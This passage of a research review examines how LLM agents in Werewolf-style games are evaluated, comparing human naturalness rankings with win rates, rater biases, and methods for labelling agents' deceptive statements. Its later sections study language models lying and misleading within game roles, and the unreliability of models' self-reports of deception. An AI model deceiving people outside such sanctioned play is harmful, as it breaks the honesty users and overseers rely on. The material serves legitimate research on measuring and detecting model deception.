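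### Did the better-ranked agents win?

The published tables allow a direct comparison for the five-player track, where the agents played 120 games. A micro average pools all of an agent's games. A macro average is the mean of its win rates in each role. The "micro" and "macro" column headings appear to be swapped, because CanisLupus won 49 of its 73 games, or 67.1%, but this figure is under "macro". The 2024 tables have the same problem. The win rates below are the pooled ones, and lower average ranks are better.

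| Agent | Naturalness (A) | Actions match talk (D) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanisLupus | 3.00 | 2.42 | 67% (49 of 73) |
| kanolab-nw | 3.13 | 2.50 | 63% (47 of 75) |
| sunamelli | 2.17 | 2.25 | 60% (45 of 75) |
| CamelliaDragons | 3.13 | 3.04 | 53% (40 of 75) |
| GPTaku | 2.54 | 2.57 | 47% (36 of 77) |
| yharada | 2.13 | 3.33 | 46% (34 of 74) |
| mille | 4.14 | 4.36 | 44% (34 of 77) |
| Character-Lab | 3.67 | 3.25 | 35% (26 of 74) |

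CanisLupus won most often but placed fourth for naturalness, with an average rank exactly in the middle of the scale. Yharada placed first for naturalness and won 46% of its games. The raters put Mille last on every criterion, but it won more often than Character-Lab, which used GPT-5 mini.

Win rate correlates most strongly with matching actions to talk (Spearman's rho of about 0.83) and least with naturalness (about 0.34). For the other criteria, rho is roughly 0.62 for character, 0.57 for context and 0.50 for consistency.

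With eight agents, these figures are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about -0.5 to 0.85 for naturalness and 0.2 to 0.98 for matching actions to talk. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they leave out the error in each agent's average rank and win rate. They also overlap too much to establish from this contest alone which criterion is more closely related to winning.

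The naturalness result is sensitive to leaving out a single agent. Rho falls to about 0.04 without mille and rises to 0.54 without yharada. For matching actions to talk, rho stays between 0.79 and 0.86 whichever agent is left out.

The 2024 Japanese contest is a second test, with eight agents scored on a scale instead of ranked. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for naturalness and 0.93 for matching actions to talk. In the English track, which had only five agents, the figures are 0.41 and 0.55. The pattern is probably real, at least for these contests, because it has appeared clearly in two sets of eight agents and weakly in one set of five.

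An agent whose votes follow from its arguments may be easier for its allies to work with, which would help it win. Votes also affect the result directly, so a criterion that mentions votes is more likely to track wins than one that concerns only language. The raters also read complete logs, which record every role and the winner, so hindsight may have led them to judge winning votes too favourably. sUper IL's random voting in 2023 is a reason to take hindsight and halo effects seriously. Showing raters each game only up to the vote, with the result hidden, would help to separate these explanations.

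An agent can write unnaturally and still win. In the 2024 English track, kanolab had a bug that left out the spaces between words. It averaged 2.67 out of 5 for natural expression, the second-lowest score, yet it won 31 of its 58 games, the second-highest total. The bug did little harm because the opponents were other agents, and a language model can often read such text without much trouble. Human players would find it tiresome and might have been more likely to vote against the agent.

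### Copies of the same agent

The extra copies in the 13-player track provide an accidental test of reliability. Two copies of the same program should get similar results, so any difference between them shows how much luck, such as the roles and characters they drew, affects the results.

| Agent | Naturalness, each copy | Team play, each copy | Wins in 13 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunamelli | 4.00, 3.95, 3.85 | 5.00, 4.80, 4.60 | 4, 8, 8 |
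| CanisLupus | 6.08, 5.53 | 4.55, 5.20 | 6, 6 |
| kanolab-nw | 6.18, 6.58, 7.28 | 5.20, 7.18, 5.43 | 6, 8, 6 |
| Character-Lab | 7.48, 6.75 | 7.90, 7.00 | 2, 4 |
| mille | 10.45, 10.08 | 10.40, 10.95 | 2, 6 |

The naturalness rankings of Sunamelli's three copies differ by at most 0.15 of a place, but one copy won 31% of its games and the other two won 62%. Each played a wolf in three games, so the number of wolf games does not explain the gap. The copy that won 31% played one game each as seer, bodyguard and possessed and lost all three, while one of the others won all three of its games in those roles. Each copy played only 13 games, so a few results like these are enough to double a win rate.

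The naturalness ranks are much more stable than the ranks for team play. The naturalness ranges for different programs barely overlap, except that one copy of Character-Lab falls among the copies of kanolab-nw. In team play, two identical copies of kanolab-nw averaged 5.20 and 7.18. CanisLupus had the best single average, 4.55, but its other copy ranked behind all three copies of sunamelli, so the contest has no clear winner for team play.

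The comparison somewhat favours the raters, because an average over 40 rankings will usually vary less than a count of wins in 13 games. The same four raters also ranked all the copies in the same ten games. If those raters shared a taste for sunamelli's style, they would have ranked all its copies highly, and a different panel might not have. A rater who recognised the style might also have based a later copy's rank on an earlier one's. The copies' ranks therefore show that this panel judged naturalness consistently, but not that other people would agree with it.

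For 2026, AIWolfDial announced a nine-player track to replace the 13-player one, and a five-player track in which agents can speak at any time. It kept both human evaluation and win rates. Games with fewer players need fewer duplicates, but the organisers would benefit from including some on purpose.

### Ranks or scores

The change from scores to ranks in 2025 solved the problem of tied scores. In 2024 the Japanese panel gave three of the eight agents the same average for natural expression, 3.67, and two others 4.00. UEC-IL had 3.67 on all five criteria. Raters who have to put agents in order cannot give everyone a 4 out of politeness, so ranking shows differences that a five-level scale can hide.

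A ranking can hide the fact that all the agents performed poorly. The organisers judged the agents' teamwork in 2025 inadequate, but the raters still had to name a best team player in every 13-player game. Ranks also do not show how far apart the agents are. The top two might be almost indistinguishable, or the first might be fluent and the second barely readable.

An agent's rank also depends on who else is in the game. Mille was in seven of the ten five-player games that the panel read. Agents that often played with mille could expect to rank above at least one player, which gave them an advantage over agents that seldom did. The published averages do not correct for this, although a Bradley-Terry model could.

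AIWolf's absolute scores hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, although such scores should in principle show whether agents are any good and whether they are improving. The best Japanese agent averaged 4.00 in 2019, 4.01 in 2023 and 3.87 in 2024. Over that time the agents went from keyword rules to GPT-4o, and in both 2023 and 2024 the organisers said that performance had improved greatly on the year before. Most likely, the raters' expectations rose with the technology, so that an agent had to be much better to earn a 4 in 2024 than in 2019. The panels also changed, which further weakens the comparison.

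Scores from different panels are more useful when the panels judge a common agent. In 2023, Kano and colleagues used kanolab as that agent because it played in both languages with nearly the same design. The Japanese panel gave it an average of 3.78 and the English panel 2.86, so they compared other agents with kanolab instead of comparing raw scores across languages. This method is still imperfect because ChatGPT may write better English than Japanese.

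The same method would work from year to year if each panel also rated a few old logs without knowing their age. In 2025, the agent mille was nearly a fixed reference point because its rules dated from 2017. Seven language-model agents ranked above it in the five-player games, which shows that they had passed a low standard. The contest had no comparable high standard, because every player in the 2025 games was a program. First place for naturalness therefore meant only that an agent sounded more natural than the other programs in its game. If the panel had also rated a few unlabeled logs of people playing under the same rules, its ratings would have shown how far the best agent still was from human play.

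## Experienced players rating speeches and whole games

When an AIWolf rater ranks an agent third for consistency, the rank does not show which speeches led to it. Other researchers have had people compare single speeches or score the play of a whole side, or have labelled mistakes that recur across many games. The unit being rated affects how much a rater has to read and whether the rater learns how the game ended. Knowing the outcome can distort the rating.

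### One speech at a time

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, compared speeches written for the same moment in a game. Their version of Werewolf has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch with one antidote and one poison, and a hunter who can usually shoot someone when leaving the game. From 300 recorded games between people, they picked about 400 moments when a player was due to speak. Five systems each wrote a speech for every moment, for a total of about 2,000.

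Two of the systems were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which summarised the earlier speeches before writing their own. Two more used the same models with instructions from the Thinker, a separate program trained on human games and self-play. The Thinker chooses what to claim and whom to accuse, and the language model turns those choices into a speech. The fifth system combined the Thinker with a much smaller language model trained on transcripts of human speeches.

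Ten people who knew Werewolf well ranked the speeches for each moment. The speeches appeared in random order, so the raters did not know which system had written which. They applied three criteria, in order of priority:

- Legality: the speech has no obvious logical error and does not conflict with the rules. A speech fails if, for example, the speaker admits to being a werewolf, claims to be the seer and to have poisoned somebody, or calls a player good and then proposes voting that player out.
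- Reasonableness: a seer reports the night's check correctly, a wolf disguises itself sensibly, and a villager makes plausible guesses.
- Other qualities: style, use of Werewolf jargon, and wordiness.

Raters gave -1 instead of a rank to any speech that failed the first criterion, and ranked the rest without ties. They were told to ignore whether a speaker's guesses about other players were correct, so a speech with a well-argued but wrong guess could still rank highly.

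Under these criteria, Ben's clumsy speech in the five-player example would rank above the courteous one, which fails on legality because it contradicts itself. The courteous speech's fluency would not help, because style comes last.

Wu and colleagues found the smallest differences in rank among villagers' speeches and the largest among wolves'. The share of speeches that the raters judged legal explains much of this:

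| System | Seer | Villager | Werewolf | All roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.6% | 93.8% | 24.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with Thinker | 96.9% | 98.8% | 28.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 96.2% | 66.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4 with Thinker | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Small model with Thinker | 90.6% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Nearly all the villagers' speeches were legal, so the most important criterion rarely distinguished them. Reasonableness did not distinguish them much either, because a villager has no secret information to report, many different guesses are plausible, and the raters ignored which guesses were right. The raters were therefore left to compare the speeches mostly on style.

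The wolf rankings depended mostly on legality. Three quarters of GPT-3.5's wolf speeches failed on legality, often because the wolf revealed its role although the prompt advised against it. The rankings therefore mainly show which systems can keep their role secret, and less about which system lies best. Penalizing every confession suits this game because it has no possessed player to whom a wolf might usefully reveal itself.

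The Thinker improved the overall ranking of both GPT models, and the small model with the Thinker ranked above GPT-4 without it. Both GPT models date from 2023, so these results are dated, but the design still has advantages. All five systems had the same role, earlier speeches and opponents, which removes most of the luck that makes win rates noisy. The generated speeches never entered the game, so they had no consequences that could sway a rater.

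For the same reason, the rankings cannot show whether a speech would have worked. When people later played against two of these systems, they often found the wolves suspicious.

Judging even one speech can take a lot of reading. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Player 8 has claimed to be the seer and accused Player 7, a wolf. Player 3, another wolf, then also claims to be the seer, vouches for Player 9 and accuses Player 8. A rater can recognize this as a well-chosen lie only by knowing Player 3's role and what Player 8 said earlier. The earlier speeches in these games often add up to more than 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

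Wu and colleagues do not report how much the raters agreed or how many people ranked each speech. They thank twelve people by name for evaluating the speeches and the later games, and two of the twelve also for discussing the work, so some raters may not have been outsiders. The criteria also overlap with the Thinker's training, which rewarded it when a seer shared a check correctly and when a wolf looked more like a member of the village side. The raters were therefore partly checking whether the Thinker had learned what its designers valued.

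Every moment came from a real game, so there was usually a human speech for it. Adding that speech, unlabelled, to the five would have shown how close the best system came to a person. But it would have been hard to disguise, because the human players spoke aloud and the software that transcribed them made mistakes.

### A whole game

A single speech cannot show whether a team uses what it knows when it votes, so Zhang and colleagues had raters score complete nine-player games in which one model played the entire village side. They compared the model before and after training, which rewarded intermediate steps because rewarding wins alone had proved unstable.

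During a game, each village agent privately records whom it suspects and what it wants its next speech to achieve. Training rewards accurate suspicions and votes that follow the agent's lead against a wolf. Accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of suspects who are wolves (precision) with the share of wolves whom the agent suspects (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

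If there are three wolves and an agent names two suspects, one of them correctly, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4.

The evaluation used 74 matched pairs of games. In each pair, the trained and untrained villages played under the same game identifier against the same model, one of five from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Zhang and colleagues left out games with incomplete records, stand-in speeches or more than 1% badly formatted output. This kept formatting errors from dominating the scores, but it also means the results cover only the agents' cleaner games.

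Raters gave 178 blind ratings, 89 for each version of the model, on five 1-to-5 scales. "Social reading" means the quality of the agents' beliefs about hidden roles.

| Scale | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 | +1.09 |
| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 | +0.90 |
| Social influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 | +1.16 |
| Human-like gameplay | 1.64 | 2.00 | +0.36 |
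| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 | +1.17 |

The researchers tested these differences using the matched pairs. If training made no difference, the trained game in each pair would be as likely to score lower as higher. In each of 50,000 rounds, a computer therefore randomly kept or flipped the sign of each pair's difference and checked whether the average gap was as large as the real one. It was in less than 0.01% of rounds for four of the scales. For human-like gameplay, it was in 6.7% of rounds (P = 0.067), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

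Training seems to have improved the agents' strategy more than it made their play human-like. Zhang and colleagues report that trained agents still repeated accusations, changed their suspicions abruptly and wrote in a mechanical format. Consistent with this, naturalness in AIWolf was only weakly related to winning. But the P value of 0.067 for the change in human-likeness does not show that human-likeness stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether strategy improved significantly more than human-likeness, although the averages make this plausible.

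The trained model still averaged below the middle of the scale on all five measures. Its scores for strategic correctness also varied far more than the untrained model's (standard deviation 1.45 compared with 0.57). In the matched pairs, the trained model's game scored higher for strategic correctness 42 times, lower twice and the same 30 times. Since the untrained model's games averaged only 1.21, most of those ties were probably pairs in which both games scored 1. Training appears to have produced some well-played games while leaving many others at the bottom of the scale.

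It is unclear how many of the 178 ratings came from people. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of them to invited human evaluators, but they also mention a "scalable evaluator", and one of their robustness checks excludes games in which the wolves' model overlapped with the "evaluator model family". Those terms would normally describe an LLM judge. The check removed games against Qwen3.7-Plus, and the gains in the remaining 59 pairs were similar, at 1.14 for strategic correctness and 0.27 for human-like gameplay. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or say how well the invited evaluators knew Werewolf.

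It also does not report rater agreement. The 74 pairs contain 148 games, so if every game received at least one rating, at most 30 received a second. A single strict or generous rater could therefore have strongly influenced some of the pairs.

The raters read the village agents' private suspicions alongside the true roles, and training had directly rewarded suspicions that matched those roles. A higher score for social reading is therefore partly a second measurement of what training optimised. The raters could also see who won, which may have influenced their scores, and the trained village probably won much more often. Its win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training, and in separate tests it won 72% to 96% of games, depending on which model played the wolves.

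Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the rated games each version won. If those games followed the same pattern, the trained model won most of its games and the untrained model lost most of its own, so a rater who favoured winners would also have favoured the trained model. The trained model's modest scores suggest that the raters did not simply reward wins, but comparing trained and untrained games with the same result would be a better check.

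### How the ending affects a judgement

Two biases studied in psychology could affect such ratings. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better because it turned out well, even when people know everything the decision-maker knew.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) republished the original hindsight experiments from 1975. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, although they were asked to judge from the same account. Across 24 comparisons, which used several stories and included false endings, reading an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage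 points.

Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know what happened, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the statement that British officers had learned caution after early defeats at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among students who did not know the ending.

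A Werewolf rater could make the same mistake with Ben. Once the rater knows Ben is the wolf, his hurry to blame Ana may look like an obvious sign of guilt, but an innocent player accused by a false seer might have answered the same way.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found hindsight bias, with a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists two smaller studies, from 2024 and 2025, as failed replications.

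The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but carried an 8% risk of death. The same decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

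Medical cases leave some room for doubt about what the doctor knew, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost, although his decision and the known odds were the same in both cases.

Most people seem to agree that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they let outcomes affect them anyway. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had, on average, given higher ratings after a success.

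In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. In their version, different people rated the successes and the failures, so nobody could keep their answers consistent by remembering an earlier one. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, ratings after success and failure differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

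Telling raters not to reward winning, as Zhang and colleagues did, is therefore sensible but probably not enough. The psychology experiments used different scales and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the trained model's advantage came from outcome bias. The bias might also have exaggerated the contrast between the strategy and human-likeness results, because raters are more likely to be tempted to raise a player's strategy score than its human-likeness score when it wins.

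Raters are sometimes right to consider the result when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence of what the decision-maker knew. If a rater has only the public log, and a village unanimously votes out a quiet player who turns out to be a wolf, the rater may reasonably suspect that the villagers had noticed something. If the rater can also read the villagers' private reasoning, the result adds little evidence about whether their decision was sound.

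### Hiding roles and results

The most direct way to prevent both biases is to withhold the information that causes them. To hide the result, researchers can stop the log just before a vote, ask the rater to judge the speeches and intended votes so far, then reveal the next day of the game and repeat the question. This keeps raters from mistaking an unlucky decision for a bad one, because they judge it before seeing its consequences.

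Rating a game at every vote can undervalue plans that only make sense later. A wolf may vote against a partner on the first day to gain trust that it will use on the third. A rater who stops after the first day could mark that vote as a blunder. Rating at every vote also takes more time than rating once at the end. Later stages still reveal something about the outcome, because the rater learns who has died.

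Hiding roles is harder, because a rater needs to know the speaker's role to judge strategy. One solution is to show the rater exactly what the speaker knew. A rater judging Dev would read the public talk and know that he is a villager, but would not know anyone else's role. A rater judging Ben would know that he is the wolf.

The vote against Ana looks much less foolish from Dev's position than to someone who knows she was the seer. If Cleo had been the real seer, a rater who saw the ending might have praised Dev's judgement.

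This method would take a lot of work for whole games. If the village side has six players, the 148 games in Zhang and colleagues' pairs would contain 888 separate points of view. One rater could not fairly judge several players from the same game, because the first player's private information would reveal some of what the second did not know. Raters also could not judge coordination across the team, which was one of the five scales.

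An easier compromise is to measure the bias on a small sample. Researchers could give the same log to two groups of raters and show the ending to only one. They could also vary the ending, as Fischhoff did. In the five-player example, the public talk is consistent with either Ana or Cleo being the seer. Half the raters could be told it was Ana and half that it was Cleo, and all of them could score Dev's vote. Since Dev had the same information in both versions, any consistent gap between the groups' scores would come from the ending.

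### Errors that recur across games

A designer cannot tell what to fix from an average strategy score of 2.38. In *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game*, Kim, Seo and Kim (2024) looked for recurring mistakes more systematically than the AIWolf organisers had. They used thematic analysis, in which readers develop categories from the material and then label each instance.

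SpyGame is a version of the party game Spyfall. Six citizens know a secret location, such as a school, and one spy does not. Players question each other, and the citizens have to show that they know the location without revealing it. The spy wins by guessing the location or by getting the group to vote out a citizen. Across the study's 168 games, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 each played the spy against citizens played by either GPT-4 (strong) or Llama 2 (weak).

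Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science began with 15 randomly chosen logs. They noted anything abnormal in the players' behaviour and reasoning, without knowing which models were playing, and grouped their notes into categories. They revised the categories over five rounds, until their agreement stopped improving. The researchers then applied the final labels to 506 steps of written reasoning by the spies. The analysis produced four kinds of failure:

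| Failure | What happens | Frequency | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A citizen names the secret location aloud | 125 of 729 citizen utterances | 0.79 |
| Dissociation | The spy treats its own words as another player's evidence | 59 of 506 steps | 0.65 |
| Memory distortion | The spy relies on something that did not happen | 32 of 506 steps | 0.49 |
| Character ambiguity | The spy forgets which side it is on or what it wants | 21 of 506 steps | 0.56 |

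The examples are easy to recognise. A citizen on an airplane asked about an airplane's maximum speed. A spy called Player4 inferred that the location was an office because "Player4" had described it as well lit. Another spy drew conclusions from a conversation between two players who had never spoken to each other. A third spy asked a question meant to help identify the spy.

The agreement figures are values of Fleiss' kappa, which suits labels in the way that Krippendorff's alpha suits scores:

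$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If annotators would agree 60% of the time by chance and they agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.5. Kappa for memory distortion is about 0.5, so another team could easily get a count quite different from 32. Annotators agree most on exposure, probably because they only have to check whether the location's name appears.

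Exposing the location also helps the spies. Against weak citizens, spies guessed the location correctly in 41 of the 63 games in which a citizen had named it, compared with 25 of the 81 games against strong citizens in which nobody had. The two groups of citizens differed in other ways, so naming the location may not explain the whole gap.

Kim and colleagues also link the spies' reasoning errors to their results. They argue that GPT-3.5, when facing strong citizens, made the most errors of memory distortion and dissociation and was also the worst at inferring the location. Their own figures do not support this. GPT-3.5 guessed the location correctly in 28.6% of the games where it was not exposed, while Llama 2 never did, and Llama 2's rate of memory distortion was marginally higher. With only four models, even a perfect match between errors and results would have been weak evidence of a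 link.

Error counts also don't measure how well an agent plays when it avoids errors. A spy who says little and guesses at random could make none of the counted errors. These models are from 2023, so the frequencies should not be applied to current agents, which may fail in ways that the four categories do not cover.

The method's particular strength is that it can find failures the other players never notice. For example, a spy that mistakes its own words for evidence may still answer the next question convincingly, so a rater who reads only the public conversation would have no reason to mark it down.

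## Labelling statements as deceptive

To count an agent's lies, a researcher has to know what the agent knew when it spoke. The game log records every role and night action, but it does not mark which sentences were lies. Depending on the study, researchers get those labels from a rulebook, the speaker, the listeners or another language model. The meaning of "deceptive" changes with the source, so rates of deception from different studies are rarely comparable.

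### What the speaker knew

A study of human players has the most explicit rulebook. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labelled 2,360 utterances from videos of people playing One Night Werewolf. They compare each statement $\varphi$ with $K$, which is everything the speaker knows for certain at that moment:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{TRUE} & \text{if } K \models \varphi \\ \text{FALSE} & \text{if } K \models \neg\varphi \\ \text{NEUTRAL} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

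The symbol $\models$ means "guarantees", and $\neg\varphi$ is the statement's negation. NEUTRAL covers guesses, opinions, questions and anything else that the speaker's own knowledge neither proves nor disproves.

Take the sentence "Ana is a werewolf" in the five-player example, where Ana is the seer and Ben the only wolf. The sentence is false whoever says it, but its label depends on the speaker:

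| Speaker | Statement | What the speaker knows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | "Ana is a werewolf." | He is the only wolf, so it is false | FALSE |
| Dev | "Ana is a werewolf." | He believes Cleo's story but cannot check it | NEUTRAL |
| Cleo | "Ana is a werewolf." | She suspects that Ana is the seer but is not sure | NEUTRAL |
| Ben | "I think Ana is a werewolf." | He knows it is false | NEUTRAL |
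| Ben | "Ana spoke first this morning." | It is true | TRUE |

The rulebook correctly separates Ben, who is lying, from Dev, who is sincerely wrong. Cleo is trying to mislead the village by saying something she thinks is probably false. Most people would call that a lie, but under the rulebook she would have to be certain it was false. Ben can avoid the FALSE label by adding "I think", because Kang and colleagues treat a misleading opinion as neutral whatever its purpose. His last statement is true, but he says it to make Ana's haste look like guilt.

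A lie can also contain a correct accusation. Suppose Cleo falsely claims to have checked Ben and found that he is a werewolf. Ben is a werewolf, but Cleo checked nobody, so her statement is labelled FALSE. If Dev correctly accuses Ben on a hunch, his statement is labelled NEUTRAL because it is a guess. In One Night Werewolf, some roles swap players' cards during the night. A seer's truthful report of the card she saw is labelled TRUE even if someone has since moved that card.

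These rules make the labels consistent, but a count of false statements misses most accusations against innocent players, which are one of a wolf's main ways of misleading the village. In an earlier version of the work, Kang and colleagues reported that 89% of accusations by inexperienced players were labelled neutral and 3% false, compared with 68% and 12.5% for experienced players. Role claims are much easier to label, since players normally know their own role.

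The rates also depend heavily on the sample. The earlier version covered 543 utterances by experienced players, including 42 role claims, of which 28.6% were lies. In the later version, which covered 1,541 utterances, 51.6% of role claims were lies.

To produce the labels, the researchers recorded each night action by hand and had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the rulebook. Human labels matched Gemini's for 96.6% of a sample from the inexperienced players' games and, in the earlier version, for 87.8% of a smaller sample. Both figures overstate how reliable the labels are, because at least three quarters of the inexperienced players' utterances were neutral and many labels would match by chance. If 70% would match by chance, the kappas would be about 0.89 and 0.59.

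### Comparing wolves with villagers

Another approach is to study how the two sides talk, ignoring whether each statement is true. Cui and colleagues did this with 5,404 public utterances that 12 language models made in the 150 games mentioned earlier. Each game had 12 players: three ordinary wolves, a "wolf king" who can shoot someone when it dies, four ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard.

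Comparing all wolves with everyone else would mix up lying with having a special role. A seer, for example, talks about checks because that is the seer's job. Cui and colleagues used simple text classifiers to show how large this problem is. One classifier separated the wolf side from the other side with 85.7% accuracy. Another separated the seers, witches, hunters and guards from the ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although they are all on the same side. A program can therefore sort speeches by role very well without detecting any deception.

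For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues kept only the 1,394 utterances by ordinary wolves and the 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They dropped the wolf king because it often imitates a special role. Ordinary wolves do this too, and their false role claims stayed in the data, so part of any remaining difference between the groups may come from wolves describing checks they never made. Wolves also know who their partners are and have a different goal, which may contribute to the difference as well.

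For the human ratings, the researchers picked 432 utterances, spread evenly over the 12 models, the two sides and three stages of the game. Leaving out the wolf king reduced these to the 392 already described. Besides the speaker's role, the researchers hid the model's name and the rest of the conversation from the three raters, who scored each of the six qualities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The differences below are wolves' scores minus villagers' scores, adjusted for the model and the length of the speech:

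| Quality | Difference | 95% interval | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation: defending oneself at disproportionate length | +0.417 | 0.274 to 0.560 | 0.902 |
| Trust performance: presenting oneself as fair or reliable | +0.318 | 0.180 to 0.456 | 0.867 |
| Self-reference: focusing on one's own position | +0.256 | 0.092 to 0.421 | 0.893 |
| Emotional overload: heavy emotional emphasis | +0.190 | 0.054 to 0.327 | 0.958 |
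| Hollow appeals: asking for trust in place of evidence | +0.077 | -0.055 to 0.209 | 0.948 |
| Certainty projection: confident claims on a thin basis | -0.048 | -0.125 to 0.030 | 0.867 |

Wolves scored higher than villagers on the first four qualities, with no clear difference on the other two. Hollow appeals had the second-highest rater agreement but did not separate wolves from villagers. The second-largest difference between the roles was in trust performance, which tied for the lowest agreement. Rater agreement on a quality therefore does not indicate whether it distinguishes wolves from villagers.

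Even the four clear differences may have little to do with lying. Wolves may defend themselves more because they have more accusations to answer, since a seer who finds a wolf will often accuse it. An innocent player facing an equally firm accusation might also over-explain. The raters saw each speech on its own, so they had to judge whether a defence was disproportionate without seeing the accusation that prompted it. A fairer test would show raters the accusation and compare only wolves and villagers who had just been accused.

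The choice of qualities also made differences between wolves and villagers more likely to appear. Cui and colleagues started with eight qualities and kept four, mainly because those four had already separated the two sides when language models scored speeches from the same competition. They later added certainty projection as a comparison because it had failed to separate them. The human ratings therefore confirm a pattern already seen in related data, and a new set of games would test it better.

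### What word counts add

Emotion was only one of the 12 categories in Cui and colleagues' dictionary. It contained 13 terms, but one of them, *tai* ("too"), produced nearly all of the category's gap between wolves and villagers. Deleting *tai* cut the gap from 0.139 to 0.002, on a scale of roughly hits per 100 words, while deleting any one of the other 12 terms left it between 0.134 and 0.146.

Players used the word *tai* inconsistently. A villager used it to call someone's vote "too absurd", and a wolf used it in a phrase meaning "does not really support". Neither use clearly shows emotion in the speaker, which helps explain why the counts matched the human ratings of emotion so poorly.

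The word counts and the raters' judgments also differed on certainty. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty than villagers did, but the raters saw no clear difference between the two roles in unfounded confidence. Both results can be right, because "definitely" counts as a certainty word whether or not the speaker has good grounds for it.

In the games, wolves and villagers spoke in different situations. To remove this difference, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager was due to speak and had six models write new speeches for each. Each model wrote one speech as a villager, one as a wolf told to speak like a villager, and one as a wolf told to avoid suspicion, for 3,600 speeches in total. The wolves told to speak like villagers used more certainty words than the villagers did (+0.164). They also scored higher on the emotion category (+0.095),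 but this difference disappeared once the researchers removed *tai*.

Some results changed direction, including the use of words associated with logical reasoning. Wolves used more of these words than villagers in the real games but fewer in this experiment. The experiment shows that telling a model it is a wolf and giving it a wolf's aim changes its language, but not which of the two instructions caused the change. Nobody checked whether the resulting statements were true.

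### Asking another model

In *Among Us*, a video game that resembles Werewolf, crewmates do jobs on a spaceship while an impostor kills them. For *AMONGAGENTS*, Chi, Mao and Tang (2024) built a text version, ran 20 games between GPT-3.5 agents and had GPT-4 sort every speech into categories. GPT-4 labelled over 40% of the impostors' speeches as deception, but few of the crewmates'.

Chi and colleagues rely only on GPT-4 to label speeches as deceptive. They do not report checking the labels against the game's records, or say whether they gave GPT-4 each speaker's role. If GPT-4 had the roles, it may have labelled some speeches as deceptive only because an impostor made them.

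Two of their examples of deception show why this matters. In the first, an impostor claims to have been busy with a wiring task, which is a lie because impostors can only pretend to do tasks. In the second, an impostor says another player seemed to be in a certain room before the killings. This may be true, and the game's record of movements could show whether it is.

The categories also overlap. Feigning innocence counts as deception, but psychological manipulation comes under leadership and deflecting blame comes under defence. GPT-4 could give a speech several labels, but a manipulative speech might still have received only the leadership label. The 40% figure therefore depends on how GPT-4 applied the categories, and the agent it measures is several generations old.

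### Asking the speaker and the listeners

A model that says what it was trying to do may be a better source than one that guesses from outside. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tested this in an eight-player game with four villagers, two wolves, a seer and a doctor. After every statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, which kind of deception it used:

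- omission: leaving out relevant information
- distortion: exaggerating or reframing something true
- misdirection: drawing attention away from what matters
- fabrication: inventing something false

The other players also judge the statement and give it a suspicion score $s$ from 0 to 1. Each listener's running suspicion $D$ of that speaker then becomes

$$D_{new} = 0.7s + 0.3D_{old}$$

If Eve's running suspicion of Ben is 0.4 and she scores his next statement 0.9, her running suspicion rises to 0.75. Because the latest statement carries so much weight, one clumsy remark can outweigh a long record of honest play.

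The speaker's own report is the standard for whether a statement is deceptive, and the results give good reason to doubt it. Wolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), and villagers called 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Villagers have no secret role to protect, so it is hard to believe they deceived people nearly as often as wolves did.

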